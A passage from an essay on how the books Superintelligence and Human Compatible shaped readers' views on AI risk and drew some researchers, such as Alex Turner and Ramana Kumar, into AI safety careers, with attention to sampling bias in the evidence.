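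Accounts of this kind also rely on memory, and a person who has changed sides may exaggerate how firmly he held the old view. Bengio's guarded optimism in the Facebook thread does fit what he wrote four years later, but the thread can't show what the book contributed. Without Russell's argument already in mind, he might have been slower to see the danger in 2023, or ChatGPT might have had the same effect on him.

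### Readers who disagreed about Superintelligence

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a Finnish data scientist with a degree in machine learning, read both books and sent friends notes on her reactions at the time, which she translates in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She borrowed *Superintelligence* in 2019 but soon gave up. When she finished it in 2021, she found parts of it so strange that she took AI risk "way less seriously" than before. She mentions Bostrom's ideas of using lie detection to stop people secretly building dangerous AI and of having a machine try to work out what superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse would value.

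She liked *Human Compatible* far more. The technical parts seemed credible to her, and Russell mostly discussed existing AI, gave no enormous numbers and tried not to sound frightening. She concluded that the subject was not nonsense and that people could study it sensibly, but that it was still remote from any method she knew. A friend who researched algorithms read both books and reacted similarly. He thought *Superintelligence* was "a bit nuts", and although he thought Russell was clearly not a madman, he decided to stay out of the subject.

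These two readers fit the theory that technical people found Russell easier to accept. But neither became convinced that the danger was pressing, so acceptance may achieve little. Hyvärinen also had reasons to be sympathetic. She helped run a Finnish effective altruism group, many of her friends there believed in AI risk, and she admits she was afraid of concluding that it did not matter.

Technical authors did not always persuade her more. Earlier, after someone recommended Christiano's papers, she had found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper from Google and others that was announced with a promise to replace speculation with precision. She considered it philosophy because it seemed to contain no mathematics, and thought it listed good engineering habits that industry would adopt anyway.

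Hyvärinen later joined an online course on AI safety and asked participants who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in the subject what had convinced them. Three answered, and all of them named *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off. People who shared her first reaction would be rare in such a course, since it was for people already interested in AI safety. Still, the answers show that Bostrom persuaded some technical readers, so it is too simple to say that he repelled them and Russell won them over.

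### How safety researchers entered the field

In *How to become an AI safety researcher*, Peter Barnett (2022) asked a similar question of eleven people who had made safety their career, including Vael Gates, who works on the social side of the field. Three said *Superintelligence* had been especially important in their decision, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. None of the eleven short biographies mentions *Human Compatible*, but several interviewees had made their choice before it came out.

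Alex Turner, who later criticised the 2019 Facebook debate, was one of the three who named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He read it in 2017, while doing an AI PhD on another subject, and it convinced him that safety was a serious problem. He changed his topic and his supervisor, and in 2018 got an internship at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. Scott Emmons read the book along with material from 80,000 Hours, and went on to do a PhD at Berkeley. The third, Stephen, switched from biology to statistics and machine learning because of the book.

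Others found the arguments through online forums. Ramana Kumar began reading LessWrong around 2008 and encountered the arguments in Yudkowsky's essays while doing a PhD on computer-checked proofs. He attended a MIRI workshop, worked with people he met there, and later joined DeepMind's safety team. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list by about 2003, and chose his university courses based on what he read. Turner had read Yudkowsky's free online Harry Potter novel the year before he read Bostrom.

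Barnett warns that his interviewees are not a random sample and that he spoke only to people who had stayed in the field. This limits what the interviews can show about the books' influence. If 1,000 machine learning researchers read *Superintelligence*, 10 of them took up safety research and 300 decided the subject was absurd, interviews with safety researchers would include some of the 10 and none of the 300. They could establish that the book recruited people who went on to do technical work, but not how it affected the field's overall opinion.

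Someone may also remember a book as a turning point when their views had changed before they read it. When Hyvärinen asked her friends in Finland what they had read before they became convinced, the most common answer was roughly that they had always found the subject important and had started reading about it for that reason. Turner's change of topic and supervisor is harder to explain that way, because he was already committed to other research.

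Turner has since rejected part of what persuaded him. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that *Superintelligence* contains crucial errors, including the claim that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. He says he has dropped the views he had based on such arguments and become more optimistic. He makes an exception for systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, which companies have since built and sold in large numbers.
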